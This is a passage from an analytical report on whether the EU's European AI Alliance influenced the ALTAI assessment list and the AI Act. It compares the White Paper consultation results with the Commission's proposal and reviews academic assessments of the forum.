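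The Expert Group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The seven requirements remained the same. The feedback had identified problems with the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules and good practice. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the AI HLEG's website for the online version, describes the revised list as shorter and more coherent. The group had made the questions easier to understand, removed overlaps, cut adjectives open to interpretation and added jumps so users could skip questions. It had also clearly separated legal obligations from recommendations, which suggests that the first draft's confusion between law and ethics had persisted in the list.

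Rugani describes the revision differently, as "much more detailed and complete", with more guidance on legal compliance and on dealing with specific risks. Both descriptions can be true if the group asked fewer questions and explained them better. The experts' own account is safer to rely on for length.

The three routes do not support Rugani's further claim that the improvement happened "largely" thanks to the Alliance. The Alliance hosted one of them and later gave users access to the online tool, but none of the listed changes can be traced to a post on the forum. Organisations that tried out the list helped to make it more usable, and they could do so without joining the Alliance.

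## What the record of the AI Act shows about the Alliance's influence

Unlike the Ethics Guidelines and ALTAI, the AI Act is binding. The Commission held a larger consultation on it than on the Guidelines, and in April 2021 it explained in several documents whose views it had taken into account.

### The White Paper consultation

The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February 2020 and collected responses until 14 June. The results page, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2020), lists the online survey's three topics: support for the development and use of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. The consultation received 1,215 contributions, according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first version of the AI Act.

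| Respondents | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33.4% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29.0% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13.2% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 12.5% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6.0% |
| Others | 72 | 5.9% |

Individuals were the largest group, and 92% of them came from the EU. Among organisations, businesses outnumbered civil society by more than two to one. The civil society respondents included 129 NGOs and 22 trade unions, but only nine consumer organisations. Of the 352 business respondents, 222 were companies and the rest were associations. About two in five of the companies were small or medium-sized.

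The Commission writes on its web page about the Alliance that these contributions arrived through "the online questionnaire and communication channels of the AI Alliance". Rugani repeats this and concludes that the forum again had a "crucial function". The Commission gives no separate figure for the Alliance on that page, in the memorandum or on the results page, so it is unclear how many contributions came through the forum.

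Very few contributions may have come through the forum itself. According to the memorandum, more than 450 position papers came in through EU Survey, the Commission's general website for questionnaires, over 400 of them with a completed questionnaire and over 50 on their own. The Commission also gives a total of more than 1,250 respondents, roughly the sum of the 1,215 contributions and the stand-alone papers. This suggests that the 1,215 were completed questionnaires, which leaves little room for contributions on the forum. Members may have learned of the survey from the Alliance, in which case the forum helped publicize the consultation.

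### How the answers compare with the proposal

The table below compares the main answers with the Commission's position before and after the consultation. The percentages come from Rugani, Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, and *Commission*, a news item in the European criminal law journal eucrim.

| Subject | White Paper, February 2020 | Answers | Proposal, April 2021 |
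|---|---|---|---|
| Need for new law | Options for a regulatory framework | 42% wanted a new framework; 33% thought existing law might need changes; 3% found it sufficient | A new regulation, with separate revisions of existing product law |
| Scope of obligations | Mandatory requirements for high-risk systems | 42.5% would limit new obligations to high-risk uses; 30.6% doubted this limit | Mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, voluntary codes of conduct for the rest |
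| Remote biometric identification in public spaces | High-risk category | 28% wanted a general ban; 29% wanted EU guidelines or legislation first; 20% wanted more conditions | A ban on real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Liability | A separate report | 60.7% wanted to revise the Product Liability Directive | Left to separate legislation |

Fewer than half the respondents supported a new framework, and fewer than half supported limiting requirements to high-risk uses. In the memorandum, the Commission nevertheless cites a "large majority" who thought that the law had gaps or that new legislation was necessary. It presumably arrived at that majority by adding the 42% to the 33%.

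The proposal followed the more popular answer on both points, but the Commission had favoured both before the consultation. Ursula von der Leyen, its president, had promised AI legislation in 2019, and the White Paper already aimed the mandatory requirements at high-risk systems. In *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a policy paper that accompanied the proposal, the Commission wrote that the consultation had "largely confirmed" its view that existing law could not deal with some high risks of AI. It also credited the public with helping to shape the policy options. But if respondents mostly agreed with the White Paper, the Commission would probably have proposed much the same law without them.

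The percentages are also a poor guide to public opinion, because anyone could answer and the results depend partly on how well campaigners mobilised their supporters. The digital rights network EDRi, for example, published a guide, *Public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with suggested answers that put human rights "first and foremost".

Other institutions had also asked for a law. In October 2020 the European Parliament attached a draft regulation on AI ethics to a resolution. The introduction to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of policy options behind the proposal, states that the European Council (the EU's heads of state and government) entrusted the planned law to the Commission and that Parliament requested it. It then describes the law as "supported by the results of the public consultation".

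#### Where the Commission changed its position

A change between the White Paper and the proposal would be better evidence of influence than agreement between them, and biometric identification is the most promising case. Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category* reported that the Commission placed it in the high-risk category in February 2020. In early September, after the Commission had reviewed the consultation feedback, a member of Parliament's internal market committee asked Commission official Kilian Gross about a ban. He replied, "We will not exclude any option," according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*. The proposal seven months later contained a partial ban.

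The timing is consistent with some influence from the consultation. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had also backed a moratorium, according to eucrim. Its proposal was broader than the Commission's eventual ban, since it covered automated recognition of people in public spaces by gait, voice or keystrokes as well as by face. Respondents who wanted a general ban did not get one either. Even if the consultation persuaded the Commission to go further, nothing connects the change to the Alliance specifically. The second assembly, held a month after Gross spoke, discussed a ban without reaching agreement.

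On other points the Commission departed from respondents' views. Most wanted a narrow and precise definition of AI, but the Commission chose one that was as "technology neutral and future proof as possible", with a list of techniques that it could update later. It also kept the rules limited to high-risk systems, apart from light transparency duties for some others, although viewers of the second assembly had voted against this limit in a poll. The poll was the clearest collective opinion on the planned law from an Alliance event.

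The Commission also had to satisfy its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments. The board gave a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December 2020, and approved the assessment on 21 March 2021 after substantial revisions. Any explanation of the final proposal has to consider this kind of internal pressure.

### From the Ethics Guidelines to the Act

In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission describes the Alliance in a single sentence, as a platform for about 4,000 stakeholders "to debate the technological and societal implications of AI", with a yearly assembly. The Commission names no result of that debate, but it says that comments on the draft Guidelines led to a revised text and that the results of other stakeholder workshops and events support its policy choices. The introduction to the impact assessment gives nearly the same history without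 the sentence on the Alliance, though it leaves the details of the consultations to an annex.

The Alliance could still have influenced the law indirectly, through the Guidelines. The route has several steps:

1. The public commented on the draft Guidelines, and the Expert Group revised them.
2. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements in April 2019.
3. The Commission drew on the Guidelines when it set out requirements for high-risk systems in the White Paper.
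4. It turned these into legal requirements in the AI Act proposal.

In the memorandum, the Commission confirms the last step, writing that the requirements for high-risk systems are "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". Rugani concludes that these rules are, in a broad sense, an outcome of the participatory process.

That conclusion holds for the Expert Group's work but is much weaker for the public's contributions. The proposal requires high-risk systems to meet standards on data and data governance, documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and security. These standards most closely match four of the seven requirements in the Guidelines: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, and transparency. All four subjects were already in the December 2018 draft of the Guidelines.

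The one requirement that the experts added after the draft, societal and environmental well-being, has no counterpart among the Act's mandatory rules. Non-discrimination and accountability, which were in the draft, also have no separate requirement in the Act, although the data quality rules are partly meant to prevent discrimination and the documentation rules make it easier to hold a provider responsible. Comments may have improved the wording of the requirements that reached the Act, or made the Guidelines more acceptable to the Commission. But none of the main subjects of the high-risk rules depends on a change that the public is known to have caused.

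One change made after the consultation has a closer parallel in the AI Act. The revised Guidelines covered AI used in Europe wherever it was made, and the Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU. But the EU's data protection regulation had applied to foreign companies in a similar way since 2018, so the Commission had a model for this without the Guidelines.

The Commission also proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of manipulation, among other practices. These prohibitions cannot have come from the Guidelines, which contain none.

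Recital 27 of the adopted Act cites the Guidelines and lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but do not create obligations by themselves. This one recommends the principles as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Societal and environmental well-being therefore did reach the final text, but as a principle that companies can choose not to follow. The recital attributes the Guidelines to the Expert Group and does not mention the Alliance.

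### The Alliance after the Act became law

The Alliance continued for 14 months after the AI Act entered into force. During that time the Commission had to explain the new rules and prepare to enforce them, and an open forum could have helped it find out what confused people. In the April 2025 version of the Alliance's web page, the Commission mentioned that the Act had entered into force but gave members no task in implementing it.

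The AI Office ran its own consultations. In July 2025, for example, AIOTI, an industry association for connected devices and related technologies, answered one on how to classify high-risk systems. The AI Office also used the questionnaire, included in AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025), to seek input for the yearly reviews of the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. Two years earlier, Rugani had proposed that the Alliance do very similar work. The AI Office promised respondents a published summary of the results, more than Alliance members had been promised in the forum's guide.

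The Act also created an Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of national representatives. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, eight months after the Apply AI Alliance replaced the old Alliance. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, who represents non-commercial interests, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, who represents commercial interests.

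At the meeting, the AI Office presented topics on which it wanted advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, then reported to the full group. The Alliance had no comparable procedure after the Expert Group's mandate ended in 2020. But anyone could join the Alliance, while the Commission appoints the Advisory Forum's members. Citizens and small organisations without a seat have to rely on public consultations or on the members who represent their interests.

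### The published assessments

Rugani studied the Alliance itself and views it very favourably. The article relies on official documents, the forum's own pages and legal literature, and includes no interviews or analysis of members' posts.

Rugani argues for the forum on the grounds that consultation gives EU decisions more democratic legitimacy and gives officials access to expertise they lack. He thinks expertise probably matters more in AI, which most citizens find hard to understand. Rugani also stresses that the Commission consulted people after each major step, and wants the Alliance to make this dialogue permanent.

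The record supports the claim of repeated consultation, but it is less clear that the Alliance provided it, because Rugani counts the web form on the Guidelines and the White Paper survey as the forum's work. The article also states that the Alliance has most of the advantages listed in general research on digital democracy, such as better-informed citizens and lower barriers for shy or disabled people, but Rugani does not test this on the forum's members. If expertise is the main benefit, the number of participants matters less than whether the Commission used what specialists told it, and the article has little evidence on that.

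Rugani's best-known verdict, that the Alliance is the best example of "participatory democracy in the field of AI on European level", is a quotation from a 2021 book by Harasimiuk and Braun, so the two works are not independent endorsements. Rugani cites the same page for the idea that the forum could help decide which AI systems to ban or regulate tightly. Harasimiuk and Braun did judge the Alliance itself, but they did so three years before the EU adopted the AI Act and could not assess the Alliance's effect on the final law. The Alliance could also be the best example in its field and still have little influence, especially if there are few others.

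Lake (2026) takes a more sceptical view of the White Paper consultation in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Lake collected 440 position papers, removed 114 that were too short or not in English, and used keyword rules to sort sentences in the other 326 by theme. A clustering program then formed six groups of papers with similar emphases. Lake applied the same keywords to the White Paper and the adopted Act, and measured how closely each group's emphases matched those of the two texts.

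Similarity fell least from the White Paper to the Act for groups that wrote mainly about oversight, standards and administrative duties. It fell most for industry-oriented papers and those that stressed innovation. Rights-oriented papers were in between, because some of their demands could become prohibitions or rules on human oversight. Lake argues that because a law has to state who must do what and who checks it, demands already in that form survive legal drafting more easily, whoever makes them.

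The thesis does not discuss the Alliance, but its explanation would apply there. One member's post called for experts "with their own voice", which gives someone drafting a law almost nothing to write into it, much less than a comment on who should test a high-risk system would. On this view, the forum's open-ended discussions were badly suited to influencing legislation, even if officials read all of them.

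However, Lake's measurements are too rough to prove the theory. One keyword for the governance theme is "regulation", the word the AI Act uses for itself throughout, which may account for part of that theme's growth. Another rule counted a mention of the Catalan Competition Authority as a statement about competitiveness. Lake also compared only the White Paper and the final Act, so the results cannot separate changes made in the Commission's drafting from those made in three years of amendments by Parliament and the member states. Lake claims only that the papers correspond to the law, not that they caused anything in it.

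*The Anatomy of Engagement* (Noršić, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, studies how Croatian groups tried to influence the Act. It uses expert interviews and documents, including the EU's register of lobbyists and Have Your Say, the Commission's general consultation website. The Alliance is not among the sources listed for tracing these efforts. The main case is the Croatian Artificial Intelligence Association, which worked with a lobbying firm and was active from the early drafts.

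Noršić also cites research showing that lobbying the Commission often works better at the Green or White Paper stage than later. The Alliance opened 20 months before the White Paper, early enough for its members to give their views at that stage. For much of those 20 months, though, the Commission and the Expert Group were asking them about voluntary guidelines.

Peer-reviewed research that does not study the Alliance itself gives further reasons for doubt. Lake cites Dür (2008), on EU interest groups, and Bunea (2013), on environmental policy, to argue that formally open consultations favour organisations with money and technical expertise. Free registration on a forum would not remove that advantage. Both theses also cite an article on AI regulation by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), but it examines what companies and other groups wanted from the rules, not what they obtained.
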